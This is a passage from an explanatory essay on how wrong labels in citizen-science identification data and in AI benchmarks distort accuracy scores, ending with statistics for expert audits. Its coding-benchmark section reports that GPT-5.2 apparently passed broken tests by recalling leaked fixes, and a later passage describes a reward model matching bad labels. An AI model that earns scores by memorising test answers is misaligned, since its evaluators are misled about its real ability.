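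Evidence from iNaturalist is less direct. *From citizen to scientist*, a study of Balearic ants, found that AI-assisted identifications were good for frequently recorded species and poor for under-represented ones. A correct consensus was also more likely when early identifiers gave a fine-level name. Such a name may attract people who know the species, or ants that are easy to identify may get fine-level names sooner. The study didn't compare the same ants with and without suggestions, so it can't separate the effect of the suggestions from how hard the ants are to identify, though a blind comparison like the one traianbertau proposed could.

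### Merlin and the Philadelphia vireo

Birdwatchers had a similar argument after the Cornell Lab of Ornithology, which runs eBird, added Sound ID to its Merlin app in 2021. Sound ID names the birds it detects through the phone's microphone. In the mailing-list post *Merlin Sound ID*, Carney (2022), a volunteer eBird reviewer in Maryland, reported a "huge uptick" in questionable records that people considered confirmed because the app had named the bird.

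Audubon's *Merlin Is Magical, but It Still Makes Mistakes* later described how this had affected reviewers' work. In a typical migration season, Carney used to have to ask for more evidence on up to 50 reports of uncommon species, and the number had since grown dramatically. Merlin's mistakes led one user to report a little ringed plover, a European bird, in Arkansas, and another to report a plush-crested jay, a South American bird, in a Michigan back yard.

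Reviewers worry more about the Philadelphia vireo, which is uncommon over much of North America and sounds much like the common red-eyed vireo. Their songs differ partly in rhythm, but Merlin analyses sound in three-second pieces. For the same reason, it often mistakes a mockingbird for the species the mockingbird is imitating.

None of this measures how many wrong records got into eBird's public data. Cornell staff told Audubon the effect wasn't yet clear, and Merlin's project manager, Drew Weber, thought some of the extra records were probably correct. Birdwatchers had likely overlooked Philadelphia vireos before. Merlin also picks up very high-pitched species, such as the blackpoll warbler, that people with hearing loss often miss. An increase in reports could therefore mean more errors, fewer missed birds, or both.

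The American Ornithological Society's *Humans outperform Merlin Sound ID in field-based point-count surveys* compared people with the app in 144 paired counts in 2023. The people made 382 detections and Merlin made 222. Someone who reports only what Merlin names will therefore leave out many birds, but the counts give little evidence of how often users submit wrong names or how many of those errors reviewers catch.

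eBird does have ways to stop the error. Its guidelines tell users to check each Merlin suggestion independently before reporting it, and to upload the recording. CLCC's *Contributing Merlin Audio Identifications to the eBird Database*, a guide from a Connecticut conservation group, quotes a stricter rule, under which reviewers should not accept a record whose only evidence is Merlin without a recording. Uploaded recordings also help to train Merlin, so eBird has a loop from app to record to app as well.

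The filters catch some mistakes much better than others. If Merlin misidentifies a common vireo as an uncommon one, eBird may flag the record. If it makes the reverse mistake, the record looks ordinary and probably never reaches a reviewer. The reviewers' complaints are based on the errors that the filters catch, so they don't show how common the other kind is.

### When Pl@ntNet let its model vote

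Bourel and colleagues explain that Pl@ntNet's model can supply an observation's first label, before anyone votes. Lefort and colleagues tested what would happen if the model also had a vote. They used stored votes from south-western Europe, so the experiment did not change the live platform.

| How the model took part | What it could do | Result |
|---|---|---|
| As an ordinary user | Gain weight by matching labels on more species | Its weight rose sharply and overpowered people |
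| Fixed weight | Cast a vote with a weight of 1.7 on every observation | Less successful than the confident version |
| Invalidating only | Make a label invalid, without changing the name | Could help clean the data but couldn't correct a name |
| Confident only | Cast a vote with a weight of 1.7 when its confidence passed a threshold | Best overall, with the threshold at 0.7 |

The first result follows from Pl@ntNet's weights, which reward range and ignore mistakes. A model that votes on millions of photographs will match the label at least once for a great many species. Suppose it manages this for 10,000 of the 11,425 species in the data. Each counts as a tenth, because the model didn't take the photographs, so n = 1,000 and

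w = 1,000^0.5 − 1,000^0.2 + 0.74 ≈ 28.4

Three botanists who have each identified 100 species have a combined weight of 24.7, and the model would outvote them. The next model would then learn mostly from this one's predictions, which Lefort and colleagues call "a dangerous feedback loop". They showed that the model gains too much weight but didn't retrain it on the resulting labels, so the damage to later models is a prediction.

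The model's weight of 1.7 is meant to limit this power. It is below 2, so the model can't make a label valid alone, but it is just high enough to challenge two inexperienced users who agree. If each user has a weight of 1.95 and the model disagrees, their share of the total is 3.9 ÷ (3.9 + 1.7), or 69.6%, slightly below the 70% that a valid label needs. More than a million observations in the data had only two votes, so this power could matter a great deal.

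But a weight of 1.7 makes it easy for the model to confirm its own suggestion. If a newcomer with a weight of 0.74 taps the model's first suggestion and the model then votes for the same name, the total is 2.44 and the label becomes valid. The confident version has the same problem when the model's confidence is high enough, because it counts the model's prediction twice, once through the user and once directly. The invalidating version avoids this problem, and if the model wrongly invalidates a label, people with enough weight can make it valid again.

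The confident version matched experts' answers best and kept the most observations. That is encouraging, but the test again used observations that experts had voted on. The model had been trained on Pl@ntNet's data, and the paper doesn't describe keeping the test photographs out of that training. If some were included, the model's votes may look better than they would on new photographs.

Lefort and colleagues advise against using the confident version as it stands, because the model's confidence is unreliable where it matters most, on observations where users disagree. About 80% of the answers a well-calibrated model gives with 80% confidence are right. Pl@ntNet's model was underconfident on the expert-labelled observations as a whole. On those where users disagreed, it was overconfident in its highest-confidence predictions, which made up about half of that group, and underconfident in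 the rest. A threshold of 0.7 therefore counts the model's vote in disputes where its confidence is too high.

The researchers suggest correcting the confidence first, for example with temperature scaling, which divides the model's raw scores by a constant. A single constant raises or lowers the model's confidence everywhere, so it probably wouldn't be enough. Disputed photographs may need their own correction.

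### Can an error grow with each new model?

People often fear that a wrong name will become more common each time a platform retrains its model. Whether it does depends on how many names come from the model and how many mistakes people catch. Let m be the share of a species' photographs that the model gives the wrong name, a the share of new labels that come from accepted suggestions, and k the share of wrong suggestions that people correct. The share of new labels that are wrong because of the model is

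m × a × (1 − k)

Suppose that 10% of the existing labels for a species are wrong and the next model trained on them is wrong equally often. If half of the new labels come from the model and people correct 60% of its mistakes, 2% of the new labels inherit an error. If 90% come from the model and people correct only 10% of its mistakes, 8.1% inherit one. The error rate shrinks in both cases, but much more slowly in the second.

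The share of wrong labels can grow if the wrong name is already the usual one. A model trained on mostly wrong labels for a species will tend to learn the wrong name and apply it even more consistently. For example, if 60% of the labels are wrong, the model might misname 90% of new photographs. If 90% of new labels then came from the model and users corrected 10% of its mistakes, 73% of the new labels would be wrong, even if all the remaining labels were right. With the more careful users of the first example, the figure would be 18%. The risk is therefore greatest for species that most people already misname and few specialists check.

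Some fungi may fit that description. The mycologist in *Log computer vision taxon guesses* reports "vast numbers" of imprecise or wrong Research Grade labels for fungi and wants iNaturalist to measure how much of the model's error comes from its training data. The audits give the complaint some support, since common European fungi did worse than the platform's average. But they don't show that the model made those labels worse.

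In a comment under iNaturalist's 2024 post on model accuracy, a user who had identified more than 2,000 records of the ground orchid *Spathoglottis plicata* reported that the model kept suggesting that name for other orchids. The user suspected that mixed-up training labels caused the confusion with close relatives. But the model also gave the name to orchids with very different flowers, which people are less likely to mislabel, so those errors may just reflect a weakness of the model.

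Both iNaturalist and Pl@ntNet train their models on labels that earlier models helped to produce. The evidence that errors grow through this loop is much weaker than the evidence that the loop exists. iNaturalist reported in 2024 that average accuracy was holding steady while it added about 1,000 taxa a month. But it measured accuracy against the community's own labels, which can't reveal mistakes that the model and the community share.

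Pl@ntNet's global model has been tested on data from outside its own platform. Bourel and colleagues report that in March 2026 it correctly identified 88.6% of single images in a test set drawn at random from Pl@ntNet's own curated labels, and 86.4% in an external set of Swiss plants. The small gap counts against the idea that shared mistakes greatly inflate the model's score, at least for the 561 Swiss species in the test, which belong to a well-studied flora. The model scored 72.1% on photographs from iNaturalist's 2021 collection. Bourel and colleagues blame the small size of those images, but the collection also covers 3,716 species worldwide, so the species may be harder too.

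Researchers could test this directly by running successive versions of a model on the same photographs, labeled by specialists who had not seen the model's suggestions. If a particular wrong name became more common from version to version, and also became more common in the training labels, that would be good evidence of a growing error. The test would have to focus on obscure species, because averaging over common ones such as mallards and honey bees would hide the effect.

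### When the photograph itself is false

All of these checks assume that the photograph shows the organism that was there. In 2026 a picture of what looked like a red-winged blackbird appeared on iNaturalist from central Brazil, far outside the species' range. According to the Irish Examiner's *AI-altured images on birdwatching forums are putting research at risk*, the bird was an epaulet oriole, which is common there. The photographer had asked an AI tool to make the picture "look better", and the tool added parts of a blackbird.

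The tool had made the oriole look like a red-winged blackbird, so an identifier who chose that species would have described the picture accurately but misidentified the bird. Extra votes wouldn't have helped, and neither would an expert who judged only by the plumage. The location revealed the error. If the tool had made the oriole look like another common Brazilian species, the record would have looked normal.

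Alexander Lees, an ecologist at Manchester Metropolitan University, and colleagues described the case in a letter in *Nature Ecology & Evolution*. *Can AI Ruin Something as Innocent as Birdwatching?* (Hawking, 2026) quotes their warning that such pictures could make citizen-science databases less useful. The researchers repeated the edit by giving Google's Gemini a real photograph of an epaulet oriole and a similarly simple request, and again got something close to a red-winged blackbird, according to Australian Photography's *Researchers warn AI could be undermining wildlife photography*.

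*“国家级新纪录”，竟是AI修出来的鸟图* (2026), from the Chinese popular-science outlet Guokr (果壳), shows how ordinary requests to AI tools can change the features people use to identify birds. Its writer asked two AI tools to sharpen a distant photograph of a black kite, taken from behind. The bird's head was not visible, so both tools invented one. The new head made the photograph seem to show the bird's underside, but the wings still had the pattern of its back. In a photograph of a sooty-headed bulbul, which has dark brown eyes, one tool made the eyes yellow and another made them red. When the writer named the species, a tool improved the eyes but extended the red patch under the tail down to the legs.

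An image generator fills in missing detail with what is likely given its training images. North American photographers take many pictures of red-winged blackbirds, while epaulet orioles are photographed much less. Lees and colleagues think this may explain why the edit made the oriole look like a blackbird. If so, retouching will tend to turn little-known species into well-known ones, a mistake inexperienced identifiers also make.

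Some pictures are fake from the start. Anderson (2026), in *Synthetic Species in Practice*, documents the second AI-generated praying mantis submitted to iNaturalist. The first had obvious anatomical impossibilities, but the second was much more plausible, and Anderson thinks such images could fool non-specialists. The Next Web's *A rare bird appeared in Brazil. AI had put it there* describes outright fakes as rarer than well-meant edits.

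Users had flagged only about 1,400 of the more than 610 million images on iNaturalist for AI use, or about one in 436,000. In *Gemini 3.5 Flash & Species Accuracy*, a user compares 12 pages of AI flags with 422 pages of copyright flags over the same period. The true number of AI images could be higher, because the AI flag was new and people can flag only what they notice. The same user gave Gemini a sharp photograph of a moth and a blurry one of a jumping spider, and asked it in one sentence to generate a new image based on each. Gemini reproduced even the blur and sensor noise of the spider picture. A reverse image search for copies wouldn't find the results, because they were new images.

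eBird and the Macaulay Library forbid AI-generated media and AI "enhance" tools, while allowing ordinary changes such as cropping and adjusting the exposure. iNaturalist has adopted a similar policy. These rules may stop the photographer who only wanted a nicer picture, provided that the photographer reads them, but they won't stop someone who wants to deceive. Asking for the original file or for several photographs from different angles would make a false record harder to produce, though not impossible.

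An AI edit can create a false record, and people have submitted invented animals, but it is much less clear how many such pictures go unnoticed or whether they have made any identification model worse. The user who tested Gemini proposed a way to find out how many go unnoticed. With the staff's permission, a small group would upload a limited number of generated pictures from marked test accounts, then count the pictures that users flagged and those that became Research Grade.

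## What do wrong labels do to an AI system's score?

A wrong label can mark a system's correct answer wrong or its incorrect answer right, so the effect of label errors on a score depends on the system as well as on the labels.

### Two ways to earn a point

The score has two parts:

score = (share where both are right) + (share where both are wrong in the same way)

Suppose that 5% of the labels are wrong and that a system names 99% of the organisms correctly. If the system's mistakes are independent of the labellers', the system and the label are both right on 0.99 × 0.95, or 94.05%, of the items. Both are wrong on only 0.05%, and even then they may give different wrong names, so the system scores about 94%.

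Another system has learned to answer exactly as the crowd does. It is right 95% of the time but scores 100% because it matches every label, which puts it six points ahead of the more accurate system.

Wrong labels have little effect on a weak system's score, because most of its recorded mistakes are real. The table still assumes that 5% of labels are wrong and that the system's mistakes are unrelated to the label errors. It ignores the rare cases where the system and the label give the same wrong name.

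| True accuracy | Score | Recorded mistakes where the system was right |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 9.5% | 0.6% |
| 50% | 47.5% | 5% |
| 80% | 76.0% | 17% |
| 95% | 90.3% | 49% |
| 99% | 94.1% | 83% |

GPT-5.2 matched 9.5% of the labels in the Colombian test, which puts it near the top row. In the bottom row, the labellers made five in six of the recorded mistakes, so engineers who studied that system's failures to improve it would mostly be studying labelling errors.

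### How far off a score can be

Real systems often share some of their labellers' mistakes, so a more general formula is useful. Let e be the share of labels that are wrong. On the wrongly labelled items, let m be how often the system repeats the wrong label and t how often it gives the true answer. It gains e × m in undeserved points and misses e × t in deserved ones, so

score − true accuracy = e × (m − t)

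If a share e of the labels is wrong, the score can differ from the true accuracy by at most e. iNaturalist's vision model scored 90.7%, so its true accuracy was between 85.7% and 95.7% if 5% of the labels were wrong, or between 88.7% and 92.7% if 2% were. Narrowing the range further would require expert answers for the mislabelled photographs.

Wrong labels can raise one system's score while lowering another's. If 5% of labels are wrong, a system that repeats all of them gains five points, and a system that answers those items correctly loses five. The two can then tie even though the second is ten points more accurate. Strong systems are rarely ten points apart, so their order on a leaderboard may be wrong.

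### Random mistakes and consistent ones

A system repeats a wrong label most easily when labellers made the same mistake many times in its training data. Early research on this question used random mistakes, which are much harder to learn. In *Building a bird recognition app and large scale dataset with citizen scientists*, Van Horn, Branson and colleagues (2015) asked experts at the Cornell Lab of Ornithology to check CUB-200-2011, a popular dataset with roughly 60 photographs for each of 200 kinds of bird. The experts found 494 wrong labels, or about 4.4%. About half of the mislabelled photographs showed birds that belonged to none of the 200 categories.

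Van Horn and colleagues tested the effect of errors on this scale by randomly swapping some of the labels in a cleaner set of bird photographs. When 5% or 15% of the training labels were wrong, a system's error on correctly labelled test photographs rose by far less than 5 or 15 percentage points. The increase was similar for a simple recognition method and a much better one, so it made up a larger share of the better one's errors. When the researchers also corrupted the test labels, measured performance fell clearly even at 5%. They concluded that builders can tolerate some wrong labels in training but need a clean test set.

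Random swaps are easy for a system to ignore because the misplaced photographs have nothing in common, but photographs mislabelled through real errors often do. Luccioni and Rolnick (2022), in *Bugs in the Data*, studied the wildlife in ImageNet, the standard test of image recognition, for which crowd workers sorted web photographs into 1,000 categories. Twenty experts rechecked 13,450 photographs of wild animals and found that 12.3% had the wrong label, ranging from 7% for birds to 27% for reptiles. The true figure may be a little higher, because the study counted a label as correct when the experts tied.

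Many of the mistakes had an obvious cause:

- Nearly all the photographs labelled "black-footed ferret", an endangered species, showed pet ferrets.
- Most of the "kit foxes" were the young of other foxes, because people call any young fox a kit.
- About half of the "leaf beetles" were something else, mostly other beetles sitting on leaves.
- Nine in ten "goldfinches" were wrong, usually because they were American goldfinches and the category was for the European species.

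A system that learns from photographs labelled this way can easily learn that a kit fox is a fox cub, and it will then get credit for that mistake on the test. Randomly swapping labels can't produce that effect, so the experiments on bird photographs probably understate the harm from wrong training labels.

### Do the errors cancel when systems are compared?

People who use benchmarks often care only about which system is better. All the systems face the same wrong labels, so the errors might be expected to cancel. If the systems' mistakes are unrelated to the labellers', they nearly do:

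gap in score = true gap × (1 − e − e × s)

Here s is the chance that a system's answer matches the label when both are wrong. With 5% of labels wrong and s close to zero, a ten-point lead of one system over another shrinks to 9.5 points, and their order never changes.

The comparison is also fair if both systems have learned the crowd's mistakes equally well, as successive versions of iNaturalist's vision model probably have. A general-purpose model is much less likely to have learned them as well as iNaturalist's model, which was trained on years of the community's labels, including the wrong ones.

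Northcutt, Athalye and Mueller (2021) gave the objection some support in *Pervasive Label Errors in Test Sets Destabilize Machine Learning Benchmarks*. They estimated that, on average, at least 3.3% of the labels in ten widely used test sets were wrong. Correcting ImageNet's labels hardly changed the overall ranking of 34 image-recognition models. But on the 1,428 images where reviewers had agreed on a better label, replacing the original labels with the corrected ones nearly reversed the ranking. NASNet, a large model, fell from first to 29th, and the much smaller ResNet-18 rose from last to first.

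That reversal is weaker evidence than it looks. The researchers found suspect images by looking for labels that contradicted the predictions of another model, ResNet-50. They then included an image in this group only if at least three of five crowd workers preferred the method's alternative label. ResNet-50 was therefore likely to do well on these images, and the similar ResNet-18 probably benefited too.

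Volkov, Kisel and colleagues (2026), in *Doomed to Re-Annotate, Forever*, avoided most of this problem by relabelling all 50,000 images in ImageNet's validation set from scratch. They found about 12% of the original labels wrong. (An expert check by Northcutt and colleagues had suggested closer to 20%, but it counted many images on which both the label and another name were right.) Four of the ten models they tested show what happened to the scores:

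| Model | What it learned from | Score, old labels | Score, new labels | Score, new labels, on mislabelled images of a single category |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EVA-02 | ImageNet's labels | 91.3% | 91.4% | 35.6% |
| EffNetV2 | ImageNet's labels | 87.1% | 88.2% | 36.7% |
| SigLIP2 | Web images with text | 85.8% | 88.4% | 43.0% |
| GPT-5.4 | Many kinds of data | 72.5% | 77.6% | 46.1% |

On the mislabelled images, these four models finish in reverse order. EffNetV2 and SigLIP2 also swap places in the overall score, but I would not read much into such a small reversal. The new scoring accepts any of several objects in a picture, which may help some models more than others, and the annotators saw suggestions from a model similar to SigLIP2.

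EVA-02 scored about 43,940 points under the old labels. Judged by the new labels, it gave about 42,570 right answers on images whose old label was also right. At least 1,370 of its old points must therefore have come from repeating a wrong label, which is about a third of the 4,150 mislabelled images in the comparison. Some of these images will be lookalikes that anyone might confuse, but with 1,000 categories, chance explains very few of the matches. EVA-02 also gave a right answer on about 1,400 mislabelled images and got no points for them under the old labels. These missing points nearly cancelled the undeserved ones, so its old score was almost right.

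The mislabelled images were also harder to classify. GPT-5.4 was right on 81% of the single-category images with a correct old label, but only 46% of those with a wrong one. Models tend to make mistakes on the same photographs as people. The 99% system in the first example would therefore probably be right on fewer than 99% of the mislabelled items and lose less than the full five points to label errors.

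### Tests made from models' failures

Label errors become much more common when builders make a test harder by keeping only the items that current systems get wrong, as many do. Guo (2026), in *Hard or Mislabeled?*, looked at the 1,892 ImageNet images that all 66 classifiers got wrong. Among those whose label could be judged, 61% were mislabelled, compared with 11.1% of all images. Only 11% showed a single, correctly labelled object, which is the kind of hard item such builders want.

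The ImageNet-Hard benchmark used a filter of this kind. For 32% of the images it took from ImageNet, none of the accepted answers is right. Guo rescored the best of 103 models in two ways. Adding the correct answers while still accepting the old ones raised its score by 8 points. Accepting only correct answers, and scoring only the images that had one, raised it by 1 point, from 64.3% to 65.3%. Under this second method, the model gained credit for about a quarter of the answers originally marked wrong but lost credit for 13% of those marked right. Adding missing answers without removing wrong ones is therefore an incomplete correction that raises every system's score.

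Even here, the strict correction moved none of the top ten models by more than two places. The rule of thumb that errors cancel is reasonable for a long list of broadly similar systems, but it is a poor basis for choosing between two leading systems, especially if only one learned from those labels.

### A 98.8% score on labels that are 10.5% wrong

The system that copies its labellers has a close real-world parallel in RVL-CDIP, the usual test for sorting scanned documents into categories such as letter, memo and invoice. Its 400,000 pages come from lawsuits against American tobacco companies, and its labels are based on an old archive's records rather than a vote. For *Data Quality in RVL-CDIP* (Larson and Leach, 2026), seven student volunteers spent about two years checking every page.

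They found 10.5% of the labels wrong. That includes 1.5% where the label fits but another category does too, and 9.0% where the label doesn't fit at all. Someone who sorted every page correctly would score about 91%, plus any lucky guesses on pages that belong to no category. The best published score is 98.8%.

That model disagreed with the labels on only 1.2% of pages. Even if all of those pages were mislabelled, it must have matched a wrong label on about 7.8% of the test pages, assuming they resemble the rest. It could learn the errors because they are consistent. Nearly a third of the "letter" labels are wrong, and 84% of the pages the team moved out of that category were memos. Memorisation may also have helped, since 35% of the test pages have a duplicate or near-duplicate in the training set.

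Learning those errors lowered accuracy much more than the benchmark's own test showed. Larson and Leach trained LayoutLMv3, a leading document model, once on the original labels and once on the corrected ones, then tried both versions on 1,002 pages from other sources. The version trained on the original labels got 83.7% right, and the version trained on the corrected labels got 97.2%. On the benchmark's test pages, corrected training labels raised the scores of LayoutLMv3 and the image-only models by no more than 4 points. Almost all of LayoutLMv3's improvement on the outside pages came from handwritten documents, which the versions trained on the original labels usually put in other categories.

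### Tests that reject working code

Coding benchmarks usually use automatic tests instead of reference labels. A system writes a change to a program, and the tests check whether it works. Like labels, the tests can be wrong.

SWE-bench Verified contains 500 tasks based on real repairs to open-source software. Three experts reviewed each task before OpenAI released the set in 2024. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes a second audit, of 138 tasks that the company's o3 model often failed. At least six engineers reviewed each of these tasks, and they found serious flaws in 59.4% of them. Many of the tests rejected correct solutions. One task's tests required a function called "get_annotation", a name the instructions never mentioned, so a programmer who solved the problem with a differently named function would fail.

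The flawed tasks make up about 16% of the benchmark. If none of them could be solved from the instructions alone, and the other tasks were sound, a perfect programmer would score 83.6%. The best system had reached 80.9%. But OpenAI found that GPT-5.2 had solved 31 tasks that the company considered almost impossible. In one, the model's written reasoning contained details from the software's later release notes, including a parameter that the tests required but the task didn't specify.

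A system that remembers the original repair can pass a faulty test, much as it could score well by repeating a wrong label. A system that solves the problem independently may fail that test, so a higher score can reflect better memory instead of better programming.

OpenAI stopped reporting the benchmark and recommended another, SWE-Bench Pro. It later withdrew that advice after estimating, in *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*, that about 30% of the new benchmark's tasks were broken. The best system passed 80.3% of all the tasks. If the estimate is right, at least one task in ten was broken and the system still passed it. Some tests checked so little that an incomplete repair could pass. Human reviewers found this fault in 9.4% of the tasks. Flawed tasks can therefore raise a score as well as lower it, so adding a fixed number of points won't recover the true score.

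### When a system is better than its labellers

A system can become more accurate than the people whose labels it learned from. If 95 of 100 sparrow photographs are labelled correctly and the other five have various wrong names, the system will mostly learn the right name and can avoid the labellers' occasional mistakes. But it can't avoid a mistake that most labellers share unless it has learned the right answer from another source.

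General-purpose models also learn from many other sources. Volkov and colleagues describe an earlier case study in which trained annotators reconsidered difficult images where GPT-4o had disagreed with them. About half the time, the annotators accepted the model's answer or added it to their own. Newer models are considerably stronger. The researchers conclude that a language model now labels ImageNet better than untrained crowd workers, though people and models do best together. For difficult species, the annotators also consulted iNaturalist, which the researchers describe as expert-verified. Some of ImageNet's corrected labels therefore probably rest on the consensus of iNaturalist's crowd.

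When a system becomes more accurate than its labellers, its score can fall. Suppose the system that repeats every label learns the right answer for one in five of the mislabelled items. Its accuracy rises from 95% to 96%, but its score falls from 100% to 99%. A team that always keeps the higher-scoring version will discard the more accurate one. Northcutt and colleagues suspect that something similar has slowly happened across the whole field, because researchers spent years choosing model designs by their scores on the same flawed tests.

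It can be hard to tell whether a system has become more accurate than its labellers, especially where the right answer is a matter of judgement. *First-Order In-Context Shapley* (2026) examined a test set of 8,552 pairs of chatbot replies, each labelled with the reply that a person preferred. The researchers flagged 450 suspicious labels, and Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro classified 191 of them as errors. Several other models also tended to agree with the AI checkers rather than the human labels. The models may have been more accurate than the original labellers, but AI models may also share preferences, in which case their agreement is not independent evidence that the labels were wrong.

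A system that agrees with bad labels unusually often may have seen the answers in training, or its developers may have tuned it too closely to the benchmark. *Auditing LLM Benchmarks with Item Response Theory* (2026) flags suspect labels by looking at which systems succeed on which questions. On the flagged items, one leading reward model (a model that rates other models' answers) agreed with the recorded label 78% of the time, compared with 38% for its peers. Better judgement is an unlikely explanation for that gap, because 81% of the flagged items proved to be mislabelled or subjective.

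## How can a few expert labels check many crowd labels?

Suppose a builder has 10,000 photographs with crowd labels and enough money for experts to label 400 of them. Sending the experts the 400 most doubtful photographs would correct the most labels, but the builder couldn't use the results to estimate how many of the other 9,600 labels are wrong. A random sample would correct fewer labels but make that estimate possible.

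### A random audit

An audit sample is a random subset of labelled items that experts label again. The builder picks the items with a random number generator, the experts name each organism without seeing the crowd's answer, and the builder counts the differences. If the experts reject a share p of n labels, the error rate of the whole collection is, with 95% confidence,

p ± 1.96 × √(p × (1 − p) ÷ n)

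If experts find 20 wrong labels in a sample of 400, the estimated error rate is 5%, plus or minus 2.1 points. Halving that margin takes four times as many expert labels. The size of the collection barely affects the margin, so 400 labels are nearly as informative about 300 million photographs as about 10,000. iNaturalist estimated the average accuracy of its Research Grade observations at between 94% and 97% by checking only 1,109 of them in its first two audits.

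The formula breaks down for small groups. If experts check ten photographs of a rare beetle and find no mistakes, the formula gives an error rate of 0% with no margin of error, when the true rate could easily be 20%. As a rule of thumb, finding no errors in n items rules out error rates above about 3 ÷ n, so experts would have to check 100 labels and find no errors to show that fewer than about 3% are wrong.

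### More experts where the labels are doubtful

A random sample of 400 contains few rare species and few disputed labels. In stratified sampling, the builder divides the collection into groups, called strata, and draws a random sample from each. Some groups can then have more than their share of the experts' time, as long as the builder weights the results by the size of each group:

error rate = Σ (group's share of the collection) × (error rate in the group's sample)

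Suppose 9,000 crowd labels are undisputed and 2% of them are wrong, while 1,000 are disputed and 30% of those are wrong. The overall error rate is 4.8%. The margins of error depend on how the builder divides the 400 expert labels between the two groups.

| Expert labels (undisputed / disputed) | Margin for the whole collection | Margin for disputed labels alone |
|---|---|---|
| 360 / 40 | ±1.9 points | ±14 points |
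| 293 / 107 | ±1.7 points | ±9 points |
| 200 / 200 | ±1.9 points | ±6 points |

The 360/40 split is proportional to the sizes of the groups. The 293/107 split gives the smallest overall margin. It comes from Neyman allocation, which assigns labels in proportion to each group's size times the standard deviation of its outcomes, here √(p × (1 − p)). An equal split is better for a builder who wants to report on the disputed photographs separately, and its overall margin is no larger than that of the 360/40 split.

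Neyman allocation requires a guess at each group's error rate before the experts start labeling. The guess can come from an earlier audit, but a bad guess can do harm, as an experiment described below shows.

### Correcting a score with 400 expert labels

An audit gives the error rate of the labels, but their effect on a score also depends on the system, so the builder has to mark the system's answers against the experts' labels too. Suppose that a system scores 90% on the 10,000 crowd labels, and that the 400 items with both kinds of label come out like this:

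| | Right according to the experts | Wrong according to the experts |
|---|---|---|
| Right according to the crowd | 336 (84%) | 24 (6%) |
| Wrong according to the crowd | 8 (2%) | 32 (8%) |

The crowd labels gave the system credit for 24 answers that were wrong and denied it credit for eight that were right. On average, they raised its score by 4 points. Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2023), in *Prediction-Powered Inference*, subtract this average gap from the cheap score:

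corrected score = 90% − (6% − 2%) = 86%

Survey statisticians already knew this calculation as the difference estimator. Angelopoulos and colleagues extended it well beyond averages and showed that the resulting margins are valid however good or bad the cheap labels are. For an average, the margin is

1.96 × √(variance of the gap ÷ n + variance of the cheap score ÷ N)

The gap between the crowd and expert scores is 1 on 6% of items, −1 on 2% and zero on the rest, so its variance is 0.06 + 0.02 − 0.04² = 0.0784. The variance of the crowd score is 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.09. With n = 400 expert-labeled items and N = 10,000 crowd-labeled items, the 95% margin of error is 2.8 points.

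The expert labels alone also give a score of 86%, but with a margin of error of 1.96 × √(0.86 × 0.14 ÷ 400), or 3.4 points. Reducing that to 2.8 points would take about 590 expert labels, so the 10,000 crowd labels helped about as much as 190 more expert labels would have.

The correction can also widen the margin of error. Suppose a better system is right 97% of the time, 5% of the crowd labels are wrong, and the system's mistakes are unrelated to the crowd's. The 400 expert labels alone give a margin of 1.7 points, while the corrected score has a margin of 2.2. Most of the answers the crowd labels mark wrong are now right, so the crowd's score adds more noise than information.

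The remedy is to give the crowd's score less weight. *Which Metrics Save the Most Human Annotation?* (2026) describes the standard method, which multiplies the crowd's score by a number λ everywhere it appears. Any fixed λ still gives the right answer on average, and the best λ never makes the margin wider than it would be with the expert labels alone. For the 86% system, the best λ is about 0.7, which narrows the margin slightly, to 2.7 points. For the 97% system, it is about 0.37, and the margin falls to 1.3 points. In practice, the builder has to estimate λ from the same few expert labels, which adds some noise.

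*Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (2026) instead builds the cheap judge's two error rates into the estimate. In the worked example, scoring with the crowd labels marks 2% of the right answers as wrong (8 of 344) and 43% of the wrong answers as right (24 of 56). The overall agreement of 92% hides the second error rate. A builder can't assume that these rates hold for the next system, which may share more or fewer of the crowd's mistakes. The builder can reuse the 400 expert labels, since they name the organism whatever the system answered, but has to work out the correction separately for each system.

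### The most that crowd labels can save

*Limits to scalable evaluation at the frontier* (Dorner, Nastl and Hardt, 2024) proves that when the judge is no better than the system it judges, no correction method can reduce the number of expert labels needed by more than half, however many labels the judge provides.

The proof has two main steps. Dorner and colleagues first show that no unbiased method has a smaller variance than the correction with the best λ. The gain from that correction depends on ρ, the correlation between the judge's marks and the experts':

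most that each expert label can be worth = 1 ÷ (1 − ρ²)

They then show that ρ² is at most 1/2 if the judge's marks agree with the experts' at least half the time but no more often than the system is right. In that case, using the judge's marks can at most double the effective number of expert labels.

An example shows where the 2 comes from. If a system is wrong on 1% of items and the crowd wrongly rejects another 1% of its answers, only half of the answers marked wrong are really wrong. ρ² is then just under 1/2, and each expert label is worth just under two. If the crowd wrongly rejects more answers, a smaller share of the answers it marks wrong are really wrong.

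The result rests on several assumptions:

- The judge marks each answer simply right or wrong. Dorner and colleagues extend the limit to judges that give probabilities, but only for this type of correction.
- The method is unbiased and uses only the marks, ignoring what is in each item.
- The expert sample is uniformly random.
- Judging an answer is about as hard as producing one. If judging is much easier, the judge can be better than the system and the limit doesn't apply.

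Dorner and colleagues wrote mainly about language models that judge other models, but the proof also covers human crowds. They say the proof applies when a crowd's majority vote is less accurate than the system.

The limit doesn't apply to the 86% system in the worked example, because the crowd's marks were right more often (92%) than the system was. A more general version covers this case. If the judge makes ε times as many mistakes as the system, each expert label can be worth at most 2 ÷ ε. Here the crowd was wrong 8% of the time and the system 14%, so ε is 8 ÷ 14 and the limit is 3.5. With the actual correlation, each expert label can be worth at most 1.7, so the 400 expert labels would be worth no more than about 670, even with unlimited crowd labels.

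How much the crowd can save therefore depends heavily on how good the system is. If a share e of the labels is wrong, the system is right with probability b, and their mistakes are unrelated, the formula for the value of an expert label becomes (1 − (1 − e) × b) ÷ e. With 5% of labels wrong, it gives these values:

| System's true accuracy | Most that one expert label can be worth | Most that 400 can be worth |
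|---|---|---|
| 10% | 18.1 | 7,240 |
| 50% | 10.5 | 4,200 |
| 80% | 4.8 | 1,920 |
| 95% | 1.95 | 780 |
| 99% | 1.2 | 480 |

Crowd labels are very useful for scoring a system as weak as GPT-5.2 was on Colombian vertebrates, but nearly useless for scoring one that is much better than the crowd. They are useless for scoring a system that has learned to repeat every crowd label, because its score of 100% can't help find its wrong answers.

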